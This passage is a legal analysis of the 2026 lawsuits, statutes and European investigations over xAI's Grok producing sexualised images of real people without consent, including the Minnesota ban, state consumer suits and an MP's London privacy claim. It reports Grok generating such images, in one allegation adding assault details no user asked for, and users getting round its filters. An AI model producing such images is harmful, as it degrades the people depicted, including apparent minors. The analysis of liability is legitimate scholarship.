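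Baltimore may be unable to use its most specific quotation. The complaint quotes the defendants as saying that Spicy mode strictly prohibits deepfakes and does not accept photographs of real people, but the footnote cites a website about Grok Imagine that is not clearly xAI's. If someone else wrote the page, xAI did not make that promise there.

Some of the complaint's numbers are also imprecise. It dates the Center for Countering Digital Hate's 3 million images to the eleven days after Musk's post of 31 December, but the Center's count began two days before the post. It estimates that 175,000 to 180,000 Baltimore residents had X accounts, but the national figures it cites give about 173,000, and an account holder may never have seen one of the images. These problems matter little to whether the companies broke the ordinance, but they could matter more if a court had to count violations.

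The city also alleges unfairness, which does not require a false statement. It cites Federal Trade Commission (FTC) guidance under which injury to consumers and conflict with public policy both count toward unfairness. Baltimore argues that people cannot avoid the injury because a stranger can alter their photographs without telling them.

xAI has more room to raise Section 230 against this accusation than against the claim of deception. The company wrote its own assurances, so nobody else "provided" them. An attack on what Grok generates comes closer to the content of the images. Baltimore has prepared for that defence by also alleging that Grok acts as "the creator of these images, not merely a passive tool".

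The paywall of 8 January may help the city too. When people without a subscription asked for an image, @grok replied with a link to subscribe. Baltimore can use those replies to argue that the companies were selling the feature, though xAI would prefer to present the paywall as a safety measure.

Baltimore wants the companies to pay the maximum penalty for each violation, repay consumers, give up their profits from the practices and change the product's design. Penalties go to the government. A woman whose picture Grok altered might benefit from a safer design, but she would still have to sue to recover her own losses, particularly if she had never been X's customer.

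Ben Yelin of the University of Maryland told Technical.ly that cities often do better when they allege breaches of state consumer law than when they rely only on local statutes. That is a risk for Baltimore, although its ordinance copies the state's definitions. *Baltimore City's Suit Against Musk Heads To Federal Court* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reports that the case had moved from the city's circuit court to federal court by 28 May. The move does not replace the ordinance with federal law.

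### What federal law requires

The Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of someone without consent, including AI-generated ones. Since May 2026 it has also required online platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. The FTC enforces the removal requirement, and the act gives victims no right to sue a platform that ignores it.

X left up the altered picture of the first plaintiff in Doe v. X.AI until the third day after she complained, so a 48-hour deadline might have shortened the delay. But the deadline was not yet in force, and the picture showed her in a bikini, which probably falls outside the act's definition of an intimate image. The act also does not require an AI company to stop its model from making an image, and a picture that stays in a private Grok session has not been published.

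The DEFIANCE Act would give victims a federal right to sue over sexually explicit deepfakes. The Senate passed it unanimously in January 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit* (2026). It then needed approval from the House of Representatives. The bill mainly targets people who knowingly make, share or solicit such images, so a victim suing xAI under it would have to prove what the company knew, as the Tennessee teenagers must.

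### Minnesota bans the tool

Minnesota's legislature regulated whoever offers the tool. Erin Maye Quade, a Democratic state senator, drew up the bill after learning that a man had used social network photographs of about 80 women he knew to generate sexual images of them, according to Rochefort's Clubic article *xAI attaque en justice l'État qui veut empêcher Grok de dénuder* (2026). The Minnesota Legislature passed the bill, *Chapter 72--H.F.No. 1606*, by 197 votes to one. It became law on 7 May and took effect on 1 August.

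The law applies to website operators, software developers and others who control such a tool. They must not let users create a realistic image of an identifiable person that shows an intimate body part not shown in the original photograph (MPR News, *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit*, 2026). An earlier version of the bill would also have banned advertising for these tools (Pampuch, *Nudification technology*, 2026).

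The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $500,000 from a company for each unlawful access, download or use, and the person pictured can sue for damages. Techdirt's *Judge To xAI* (2026) quotes a filing in which xAI calls this "strict liability" with "no safe harbor". On that reading, a company could owe the penalty even if it had taken reasonable precautions.

The law exempts tools that require substantial technical or artistic skill from a person who directs and controls the result, according to *Nudification technology* (Davis and Pampuch, 2026). An ordinary photo editing program would probably be exempt, but a service that needs only a short typed request would not. Section 230 leaves open how the user's part in making an image affects the company's responsibility. Under this law, the company bears more responsibility when the user does less skilled work.

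#### xAI's challenge

xAI sued Minnesota's attorney general, Keith Ellison, on 27 July, five days before the law took effect. It argues that the law violates the First Amendment, the constitutional protection of free speech, because it bans images according to their content and covers far more than abuse. TechSpot's *Elon Musk's xAI fails to block Minnesota law banning AI-generated nudify apps* (2026) lists the company's examples, which include shirtless men, harmless swimwear pictures and a satirical image of two American politicians as sumo wrestlers.

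xAI also calculated that it could owe $50 billion in penalties if users generated 100,000 forbidden images. That figure assumes a court would impose the maximum of $500,000 for every image. It is also hard to reconcile with xAI's statement to the appeals court that Grok Imagine has "rigorous protections" against sexualised images of real people, since effective protections should keep violations low. xAI can answer that its protections target abuse, while the law also punishes images that hardly anyone would call abusive.

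News coverage of the challenge focuses on free speech, but Section 230 could also help xAI because it overrides conflicting state law. Minnesota would penalise a company for what its users make, and a court might not allow that if it considered the user the sole creator. xAI could keep this argument consistent with its free speech argument by defending its users' right to make pictures rather than its own right to make them.

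The US Justice Department supported xAI, arguing that Minnesota's law went much further than the federal ones and could hold back AI technology, according to Klasfeld (2026), in *Musk’s company loses fight on ‘nudification’ ban*. Minnesota's law does go further than the Take It Down Act, which concerns publication without consent, because it can apply to an image that nobody shares. But a state may generally go further than Congress unless federal law or the Constitution prevents it, so this difference alone does not make the law invalid.

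Mike Masnick, who criticised the Harwood suit, thinks xAI has a good case here. He mainly objects that the law applies regardless of consent, so it could penalise xAI even if a man edited a photograph of himself and liked the result. Masnick also points out that Minnesota's Supreme Court had already shown the legislature how to write such a law when it upheld the state's ban on sharing intimate images without consent. Because that ban regulated speech by its content, it had to satisfy strict scrutiny, the most demanding constitutional test, which requires a law to serve a compelling purpose and restrict no more speech than that purpose requires.

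The American Civil Liberties Union of Minnesota, which supported an earlier version of the bill, now says the final version fails to balance free speech against remedies for victims. Its change of position gives xAI's argument some weight, because the group has no obvious interest in protecting Grok. The law's treatment of consent is the hardest part for the state to defend. A law limited to images made without the consent of the person pictured would still cover the conduct that led Maye Quade to write the bill. But an AI company usually cannot tell whether that person has consented, and a law that made the company liable only if it knew they had not might rarely apply.

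#### Why the judge refused to block the law

Judge Donovan Frank of the federal court in Minnesota denied xAI an emergency order on 31 July. On 4 September he also denied a preliminary injunction, which would have suspended enforcement while the case continued. To get one, xAI had to show, among other things, that it would suffer irreparable harm, meaning harm that a later judgment could not fix.

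Frank thought xAI's delay was evidence against its claim of harm. He wrote that if the company had really feared such harm, it would not have waited almost three months to challenge the law after it passed. Masnick finds this reasoning odd given the size of the penalties, and says that companies often challenge such laws shortly before they take effect.

Frank also found that the balance of harms favoured the state "steeply". xAI had not disputed that Minnesota had an interest in curbing these images. Frank accepted the legislature's reason for regulating the companies that supply the tools, which was that "curtailing user violations after harmful images are circulated is not enough". This reasoning conflicts with xAI's position that the offender should answer for the image.

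But his ruling did not decide whether the law was constitutional. He called the constitutional issues complex and left the First Amendment question for later, according to MPR News (2026). Some of the evidence he cited fits the law poorly. The Center's estimate includes people in swimwear, and he treated every image that appeared to show a child as one that did.

xAI had told the court that the law would force it to restrict image editing. On 3 August Masnick could find no announcement of any change. By the time of the September ruling Grok had changed in the state, according to Ticong (2026), in *Minnesota’s AI ‘Nudification’ Law Already Changed Grok*. Plaintiffs elsewhere could cite this as evidence that xAI can restrict the feature when it has a financial reason to do so. xAI could cite it as evidence that the law suppresses lawful editing.

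#### The appeals court puts the law on hold

xAI appealed, and on 2 October the federal appeals court for the Eighth Circuit halted enforcement until it decides the appeal. Its order was one sentence long and gave no reasons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026). Courts normally consider an appeal's chance of success before granting such an order, so the judges may have seen some merit in xAI's case. Without reasons, nobody can tell whether they doubted the law itself or only Frank's view of the delay.

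The order may also not protect other companies, because in July xAI had asked for protection only against enforcement "against xAI", according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order*. The defendant is the attorney general, and an order against him may not stop a victim from suing for damages.

### Oregon and Virginia sue

Oregon and Virginia filed separate but similar suits on 23 November. Like Baltimore, they rely on consumer law. Both name X Corp. and SpaceX among the defendants.

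| Suit | Original court | Law | Main accusations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baltimore, March | Baltimore City Circuit Court, later federal court | City Consumer Protection Ordinance | Misleading assurances and unfair design |
| Oregon, November | Multnomah County Circuit Court | Unlawful Trade Practices Act | Misrepresented safety, undisclosed risks and "unconscionable" practices |
| Virginia, November | State court in Richmond | Virginia Consumer Protection Act | False claims to have built and enforced safeguards |

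Oregon says Grok lacked protections that are standard in the industry. Silverman reports that the state lists testing and filters, as the first Doe complaint does, and adds independent evaluation and effective monitoring of how users get around restrictions. Oregon can argue that the companies described Grok as safe while knowing that these protections were missing or weak.

The complaint from Virginia's attorney general, Jay Jones, puts more emphasis on motive. It alleges that the companies removed standard safeguards and marketed a "spicy mode" to attract users to a "lagging product", according to OPB's *Sexual images from Elon Musk’s AI chatbot harmed consumers* (2026). Like the Tennessee plaintiffs, Jones cites the instruction that "teenage" or "girl" need not mean underage. The instruction is easy to authenticate because xAI had published it, but xAI can also say that it concealed nothing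 about the instruction.

The "Spicy" marketing creates a difficulty for the states too. Advertising permissive sexual content supports the claim that the companies chose weak safeguards, but it fits less well with the claim that they led consumers to expect strict ones. The states can answer that a customer might expect lawful adult content along with firm protection for children and people who had not consented, which is roughly what the written policies promised.

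Virginia also calls X's January statements about its new limits false, deceptive or misleading, because users could still make such images in Grok's app and on its website. X had promised only that the @grok account would stop, so its statements may have been literally true. Consumer law can still apply to a true statement that leaves a false impression. A court would have to decide whether ordinary readers noticed how narrow the promise was.

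The state wants the companies to stop the alleged violations, give up any profits from them and pay $2,500 for each wilful violation. The total depends on what the court counts as a violation. For example, ten misleading statements would bring a penalty of $25,000 if each statement were one violation, but $250 million if the court instead counted each of 100,000 Virginian users they reached. Jones has left the number of violations to be proved at trial.

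OPB reports that both complaints draw heavily on published journalism. News investigations can show what Grok produced and what the companies said in public. The states will probably also need internal messages and test results to show that the violations were wilful.

#### xAI's reply

xAI answered the same day that sexual content involving minors was "abhorrent" and had no place in Grok, and that the same went for explicit images of real people made without their consent. It blamed users who had broken its terms and worked "aggressively to circumvent our safeguards", and said it had tightened its protections and keeps adjusting them as offenders change tactics.

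The reply addresses only part of the states' case. If offenders defeated serious safeguards, that would help xAI rebut the accusation of poor design, but it would not show that the company had described those safeguards accurately. The assurances that the states call misleading also include the terms that users broke.

xAI made a more specific claim as well, that its software screens "every prompt before an image is generated" and checks every image afterwards. These are two of the protections Oregon says were inadequate. Both sides could be right if xAI improved its filters during 2026, because Oregon's evidence comes largely from the winter. But the company has now made a new public assurance. If tests showed that some prompts or images went unchecked, a state could add the November statement to its list of misleading claims.

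### What the NCMEC reports can prove

Citing data given to Congress, Oregon alleges that xAI, beginning in 2025, sent NCMEC more than 135,000 reports of suspected child exploitation, and that investigators could initially act on fewer than 13,500 because the rest lacked information they needed. By those figures, at least nine in ten reports were of little immediate use to the police, the same proportion that the Tennessee plaintiffs allege.

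xAI presents its reports as proof of diligence. It used the figures from the Harwood complaint in its dispute with Minnesota too. Each report shows that the company noticed something and told the authorities. A company that never looked for CSAM would have almost nothing to report.

Oregon treats the reports as evidence of how much suspected abuse there was and that xAI knew about it before the January outcry. xAI cannot easily take credit for sending so many reports and also deny that it understood the problem. The missing information supports a separate accusation, that "zero tolerance" meant less in practice than it suggested. If a report does not help the police find the person responsible, he can carry on elsewhere after xAI closes his account.

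The word "initially" means that xAI may have supplied the missing details later, and xAI told the Senate that it had improved its reports. How to interpret the arrest figures also depends on the share of reports that the police can use. If only a tenth of the 2026 reports had been usable, the police would have made about one arrest per 30 usable reports, compared with one per 300 reports overall.

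Oregon's evidence on scale does not clearly show how much Grok contributed. The state links Grok's image tools to an 88 per cent rise in combined reports from xAI and X Corp., from 116,850 in December 2025 to 220,234 in January 2026. But xAI counted only 73,604 reports of its own for 2026 up to mid-July. Even if it had sent them all in January, X Corp. would have sent the other two-thirds of that month's total. X Corp.'s reports can concern real photographs that users posted on the social network as well as pictures from Grok.

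As with xAI's own figures, the rise may partly reflect better detection. If courts treated every increase as evidence of guilt, companies would have a reason to look less carefully. Oregon's case would be stronger if the state could separate reports about images Grok made from reports about blocked requests or photographs users uploaded, and show what xAI did after each report.

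## June to November 2026: the London privacy claim and the European investigations

Jess Asato, a Labour MP, filed a claim against X.AI LLC at the High Court in London on 3 June 2026. *Who answers for AI*, a commentary by the London law firm Slaughter and May, describes it as probably the first English claim over non-consensual intimate deepfakes. Because Section 230 does not protect xAI in England, the court can consider how far a company is liable for an image its model generated at someone else's request, a question American courts may never reach. xAI's defence is dated 29 October, and the case has not yet gone to trial.

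### The images and the claim

On 6 January Asato posted on X that using AI to strip women without consent was sexual assault. Users began asking Grok for such images of her around 11 January, according to JURIST's *UK lawmaker suing Musk’s xAI to stop Grok generating sexualized images* (2026), and the next day she posted that she had not consented. Grok produced pictures of her in a bikini and a video that implied a sexual assault but contained no nudity. Asato says X repeatedly rejected complaints about the material and removed it only after a lawyer got in touch, according to Tech Times' *MP Who Campaigned Against AI Porn Says Grok Generated Sexualised Images* (2026). Users also reshared the images and generated more from them, according to Stanciuc's *A UK MP’s lawsuit could decide whether xAI answers* (2026).

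The dates help Asato, because Musk had been answering complaints about Grok's images for more than a week by then. The paywall was also in place, so if @grok supplied the pictures of her in its replies, the people who asked for them were probably paying customers.

Her lawyers argue that the way xAI built and trained Grok made the content possible, according to The Next Web's *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok* (2026). They cite the same permissive system prompt as the San José plaintiffs and allege that xAI weakened earlier safety filters. They also say that Grok added parts of the assault in the video that no user had requested.

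#### Misuse of private information

The first ground is a tort that English judges developed in the 2000s. In Campbell v MGN (2004), the House of Lords ruled for the model Naomi Campbell after a newspaper printed details of her treatment for drug addiction and a photograph of her outside a meeting. A court takes two steps:

1. It asks whether the claimant had a reasonable expectation of privacy in the information.
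2. If she did, it weighs her privacy against the other side's freedom of expression.

The first step depends on all the circumstances. In Murray v Express Newspapers (2008), the Court of Appeal listed several, including what the claimant was doing, the purpose of the intrusion, its effect on her and whether she had consented.

#### Data protection

The second ground is the UK General Data Protection Regulation (UK GDPR), together with the Data Protection Act 2018. These laws govern the processing of personal data, which is information relating to an identifiable living person. Most of the duties fall on the "controller", the person or organisation that decides, alone or with others, why and how the data is processed.

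A gym that collects its members' phone numbers to bill them is a controller. If it hires a firm to text them reminders, the firm is normally a "processor", because it uses the numbers only as the gym instructs.

Asato says xAI was the controller for Grok's design, training and instructions, and for the images it published. She relies on five articles of the UK GDPR:

- Article 5 requires fair, lawful and transparent processing of accurate data.
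- Article 6 requires a legal ground, such as consent or a legitimate interest that outweighs the person's own.
- Article 9 sets stricter conditions for sensitive data, including data about someone's sex life.
- Article 21 gives people a right to object to some kinds of processing.
- Article 25 requires controllers to build data protection into the design of their systems.

She wants damages and a declaration that xAI acted unlawfully. The damages she seeks include aggravated damages, which English courts can award when a defendant's conduct made the injury worse. On 28 July she also asked for an order requiring xAI to delete every copy of the images and adopt "effective and permanent technical measures" so that Grok cannot generate images of her or train on her data.

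### Whether an obviously fake picture can invade privacy

xAI says it removed the images that broke its terms, including the video. It defends the ones it left online by arguing that "reasonable and sensible persons" would take them to be "AI-generated, fictitious and implausible", Claims Journal reports. On that view, Asato had no reasonable expectation of privacy in them.

Similar reasoning has succeeded in a defamation case. In Charleston v News Group Newspapers (1995), a tabloid printed pictures from a computer game whose makers had put two soap actors' faces on other people's nearly naked bodies. The actors lost in the House of Lords because the article made clear that the pictures were fake, and readers who knew that had no reason to think worse of them.

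But privacy law protects more than reputation. In Campbell, Lord Hoffmann said the tort protected human autonomy and dignity. A fake sexual image can damage both even if everyone who sees it knows it is fake. In McKennitt v Ash (2006), where the singer Loreena McKennitt sued over a former friend's book, the Court of Appeal held that private information does not lose its protection because it is false. That helps Asato only partly, because the judges were considering statements about McKennitt's life that readers might believe, and xAI says nobody would believe these pictures.

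xAI can also cite Fenty v Arcadia (2015), a case about a T-shirt with the singer Rihanna's photograph on it. She won because shoppers might think she had endorsed the shirt, but the Court of Appeal said that English law gives celebrities no general right to control the use of their image. Asato must therefore show that the pictures intrude on her private life and do not merely use her face.

Her solicitor, Lucie Audibert, argues in Computer Weekly's *Lucie Audibert, solicitor in MP Jess Asato’s Grok case* that making an image look exactly like someone in order to degrade her is a misuse of private information. The Murray list includes the purpose of an intrusion and its effect on the victim, so this argument has some support in existing law. However, Slaughter and May point out that no English court has yet applied the tort to the output of generative AI.

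The word "implausible" fits some of the pictures better than others. Tech Times reports that users also had Grok show Asato with extremist political symbols and as pregnant with quintuplets. Few people would mistake the pregnancy picture for a photograph. But a picture of a woman in a bikini is plausible, and, as with the defamation claim in San José, viewers may not realise it is fake once somebody reposts it without the request to Grok.

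The claim over the political images could also fail at the second step, because English courts strongly protect satire of politicians, but a sexual image of an MP adds much less to public debate.

If a court accepted this defence in full, anyone could publish a realistic nude deepfake without committing this tort, provided the caption said it was made with AI. A judge could avoid that odd result by treating the fact that an image is fake as one circumstance among several. xAI would then have a good defence for the absurd pictures but a poor one for the sexual ones.

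#### Who misused the information

Even if the images were private, Asato has to show that xAI itself misused them. In Warren v DSG Retail (2021), hackers had stolen customers' details from a chain of electronics shops. The High Court held that failing to keep the details safe was not misuse, because the tort requires the defendant to do something with the information. xAI could argue that its alleged fault was also a failure to stop other people.

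That argument is hard to apply to pictures that @grok posted. The electronics chain did not publish its customers' details, but xAI's model generated these images and the company's account posted them. The Warren ruling would help xAI more if a user had made an image privately in Grok's app and then shared it himself.

### Whether the author of the prompt controls the data

xAI's answer to the data protection claim is that it "did not determine the content of the relevant users' prompts". This is probably true of the words that users typed, but a controller is the person who decides why and how data is processed, and someone other than the author of a request can decide that.

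The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected a comparable defence in Google Spain (2014). Google did not write the web pages it indexed, and its users chose which names to search for. The court still held that Google was a controller, because it decided the purposes and means of its search engine. English trial judges generally still follow pre-Brexit EU rulings on data protection.

A later EU case limits the argument. In Fashion ID (2019), a clothing retailer had put Facebook's "Like" button on its website, which sent visitors' data to Facebook. The court held that the retailer was jointly responsible for collecting and sending the data, but not for what Facebook did with it afterwards. A judge would therefore have to consider each stage of making an image separately:

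| Stage | What the user decides | What xAI decides |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Nothing | Which data to use and for what purpose |
| Request | Whose picture to alter, and how | Which requests Grok accepts, and whether software rewrites them |
| Generation | Nothing beyond the request | How the model works and what its filters block |
| Publication by @grok | To ask in public | That @grok replies in public with the image |

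xAI's point about prompts is strongest at the second stage, and even there it sets the limits on what users can request. xAI might say that it was only a processor carrying out instructions, like the firm that texts the gym's members. A processor that starts making the important decisions itself counts as a controller, however, and adding details that nobody requested would be an example.

Asato replied in a statement on 19 November that the company admits it built the model, rewrote requests, took images from across the internet and published the results from its own account, yet claims to be "a neutral bystander". This is her summary of the defence, and the details of the rewriting matter. Software that expanded "bikini" into a description of fabric and lighting would hurt xAI less than software that added sexual violence. The public replies are the simplest part of her case, because she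 can show whose account posted them without knowing how the model works.

A more recent EU judgment, Russmedia (2025), closely matches the facts of her case. It does not bind English courts, but they may take its reasoning into account. Somebody had placed an advertisement on a Romanian website that falsely presented a woman as offering sexual services and included her photographs. The Court of Justice held that the website was a controller of the woman's data even though a user had written the advertisement, and that it should have checked for sensitive content of this kind before publishing.

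#### What would still be in dispute

If xAI was a controller, Asato would also have to prove that it broke the rules. xAI might argue that a fake picture is not personal data about her, but that looks difficult because the picture starts from her real face and is meant to be recognisable as her. Inaccurate information about a person can still be personal data, which is why the law has a rule on accuracy. It is less certain that Article 9 applies, since an invented sexual scene reveals nothing about her actual sex life.

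Article 25 may suit her case best. It requires measures appropriate given the available technology, their cost and the risk to people. This standard resembles the American test for a safer design, so Reuters' finding that three rival chatbots refused similar requests would be useful evidence in London too.

Audibert says her team knows very little about how Grok works, because AI companies don't publish those details. English procedure should help, since each side normally has to disclose relevant documents, including ones that harm its own case. Internal warnings could be important. Computer Weekly reports that Devin Kim, an engineer who left xAI in September 2025, is suing it in the US for wrongful dismissal. He says he complained repeatedly that xAI's neglect of safety made unlawful acts virtually certain. His reported complaint is about safety in general, so Asato would still need documents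 about image editing.

Under data protection law, if xAI and a user were both controllers of the same processing and both responsible for the harm, Asato could collect the full compensation from xAI, as in the American states with joint and several liability. Proving that the user was to blame would therefore not be enough to clear xAI.

### What the order would require

Asato compares Grok to a faulty car and says that fixing the fault later does not undo the damage (Lawless, 2026, *UK lawmaker says she is suing Elon Musk's company*). Her argument supports awarding damages for January, even if xAI has since improved its safeguards. The order she wants concerns future conduct, and xAI says she is not entitled to it.

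Such an order would also be awkward to carry out. A filter on Asato's name would miss a photograph that a user uploads without naming her. To recognise her face, xAI would probably have to keep a biometric template of it, which is itself sensitive data. A general rule that Grok must not sexualise any real person would avoid the need to identify her, but it would cover far more people than the claimant. A complete ban on images of her would also block harmless pictures and political cartoons. A judge who found a breach could write a narrower order, such as one limited to sexualised images.

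A Dutch court has already acted against Grok. Offlimits (2026), an Amsterdam foundation that fights online abuse, summoned X.AI LLC and the companies behind X to an urgent hearing, and in March the court imposed a ban in the Netherlands, JURIST reports. The ban weakens any argument that a national court cannot give a foreign AI company such an order. However, it came from a summary procedure, in which judges decide quickly and on limited evidence.

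Asato hopes other victims will join her. A win would set a precedent that helps them, but English law makes it hard to sue on behalf of a whole class. In Lloyd v Google (2021), the Supreme Court blocked a claim on behalf of about four million iPhone users because each would have had to prove individual damage. Other victims of Grok would probably have to come forward and show how the images harmed them.

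### The London defence and the Texas complaint

In both courts, xAI emphasises users' choices. In London it says that it did not write their prompts, and in Texas it says that Grok refused Terry Harwood's requests and that he kept trying. These arguments are consistent, because a user and a company can both be at fault and the two cases concern different users and images.

The positions conflict more on the question of control. To show a Texas judge that it behaved responsibly, xAI describes a system that refuses requests, detects abuse and reports it in tens of thousands of cases. The more convincing that description is, the harder it is for xAI to argue in London that users controlled the processing, because deciding which pictures Grok will make is a decision about the means of processing. xAI could reply that a photo printer that refuses illegal pictures does not become responsible for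 all the others it prints, though a printer does not design the pictures or display them publicly.

xAI's positions on harm in the two cases are also somewhat in tension. In Texas, it accuses Harwood of turning ordinary photographs of people, including adults, into sexual ones without their consent, and it relies on a rule against violating someone's privacy. In London, it says that people in obviously fictitious images have no reasonable expectation of privacy. xAI could reconcile these positions by showing that Harwood's alleged images were realistic and the remaining ones of Asato are not. Its contract can also forbid things that privacy law allows.

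xAI's description of Grok as a "neutral tool" in the Texas complaint may cause the company the most trouble. Asato says xAI's defence admits that software rewrote requests and added graphic details. If it does, Harwood's lawyers could ask whether the same software changed his requests.

### Whom the European authorities are pursuing

#### Paris

Of the authorities in these European cases, only French prosecutors are seeking criminal proceedings against Musk personally. The cybercrime unit of the Paris prosecutor's office opened its investigation of X in January 2025, before the flood of sexual images from Grok, and searched the company's French premises in February 2026, according to CP24's *French prosecutors summon Elon Musk over allegations of child abuse images* (2026). Musk did not appear for questioning on 20 April. On 6 May the prosecutor's office handed the case to investigating judges,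 who have wider powers.

The Paris prosecutor's statement (Parquet de Paris, 2026) lists nine groups of suspected offences, most of which concern data and the running of the platform. The others include complicity in possessing and distributing CSAM, and publishing algorithm-generated sexual content that shows a person without their consent. The publishing offence would fit @grok's public replies better than a picture that stayed in a private session. Complicity under French law requires that someone else committed the main offence and that the accomplice knowingly helped, so prosecutors face much the same question about xAI's knowledge as the Tennessee teenagers do.

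The Paris prosecutor's office asked the judges to place X.AI Holdings, X Corp., xAI, Musk and X's former chief executive Linda Yaccarino under formal investigation. The judges could do so by warrant if those named failed to appear, according to Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026). Formal investigation makes someone a suspect with rights of defence and can end without a trial. Musk called the original inquiry politically motivated in 2025. He also welcomed a report that US justice officials had refused to help the French, according to CP24.

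The prosecutors were still waiting in late August. *Elon Musk : qui est Johanna Brousse* (Noude, 2026) reported that Brousse, who heads the cybercrime section, calls in a forthcoming book for Musk to be placed under formal investigation. That month iPhoneSoft's *La justice française repart à l'offensive contre Elon Musk et X* (2026) relayed unconfirmed reports that French magistrates wanted to treat X as a co-author of its users' offences. X would then lose the protection European law gives services that merely host other people's content. Prosecutors may not need so large a change for Grok's pictures, since X's users did not generate them.

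#### Brussels and London

The European Commission opened its investigation under the Digital Services Act in late January. Bloomberg Government describes it as an inquiry into how people use Grok to make and spread CSAM. The act requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. It therefore applies to X, including its decision to build Grok into the site, but it is less clear that it applies to Grok's separate app. The Commission can fine a platform up to 6 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover.

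Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, is also investigating X under the Online Safety Act and can fine it up to 10 per cent of its global turnover. The act was written mainly for services on which users share content with each other, and Asato has campaigned to bring AI chatbots within it. The act gives victims no right to sue, Audibert says, which helps explain why her client relies on older law. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, is separately investigating both the platform and the company behind the model. It is therefore considering much the same issues as the High Court, but any fine would go to the state.

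Claims Journal still described Grok as subject to inquiries in several countries on 20 November.

#### New offences and bans

Since February 2026 it has been a crime in England and Wales to create a non-consensual intimate deepfake of an adult, or to ask for one. The offence applies to the user, and Computer Weekly reports that the first person convicted, in June, was a man whose phone already had monitoring software on it because of an earlier offence. A bikini picture may not count as intimate under the statute, which is another reason for Asato to base the claim on privacy.

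According to Slaughter and May, the Crime and Policing Act 2026 makes it illegal for a company or its officers to make or supply a generator of such images, even from abroad, with a maximum sentence of three years. The offence was due to take effect on 29 June. Computer Weekly says it covers tools "specifically designed" for the purpose, a description that would fit a nudification app better than a general chatbot. A prosecutor might point to Spicy mode, but xAI could answer that it offered the mode for lawful adult content.

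The EU has also agreed a ban on non-consensual intimate deepfakes, according to The Next Web. How much it affects xAI depends on whether it covers general-purpose models with weak safeguards or only tools sold for undressing people. A 2024 EU directive already covers users, giving member states until June 2027 to make it a crime to create sexual deepfakes and share them publicly without consent. A new ban could not normally be used to punish anyone for the images of January 2026, so Asato's claim would still depend on the privacy and data protection law in force at the time.

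| Proceeding or law | Main target | Latest reported position |
|---|---|---|
| Asato's claim | xAI, as maker of the model and publisher | Defence dated 29 October 2026 |
| Paris investigation | xAI, X, Musk and Yaccarino | With investigating judges since May 2026 |
| European Commission | X, as a platform | Opened in January 2026 |
| Ofcom | X, as a platform | Opened in January 2026 |
| Information Commissioner's Office | xAI and X, as users of personal data | Opened in early 2026 |
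| UK offence of creating or requesting deepfakes | The user | In force since February 2026 |
| UK offence of supplying a generator | The toolmaker and its officers | Due in force on 29 June 2026 |
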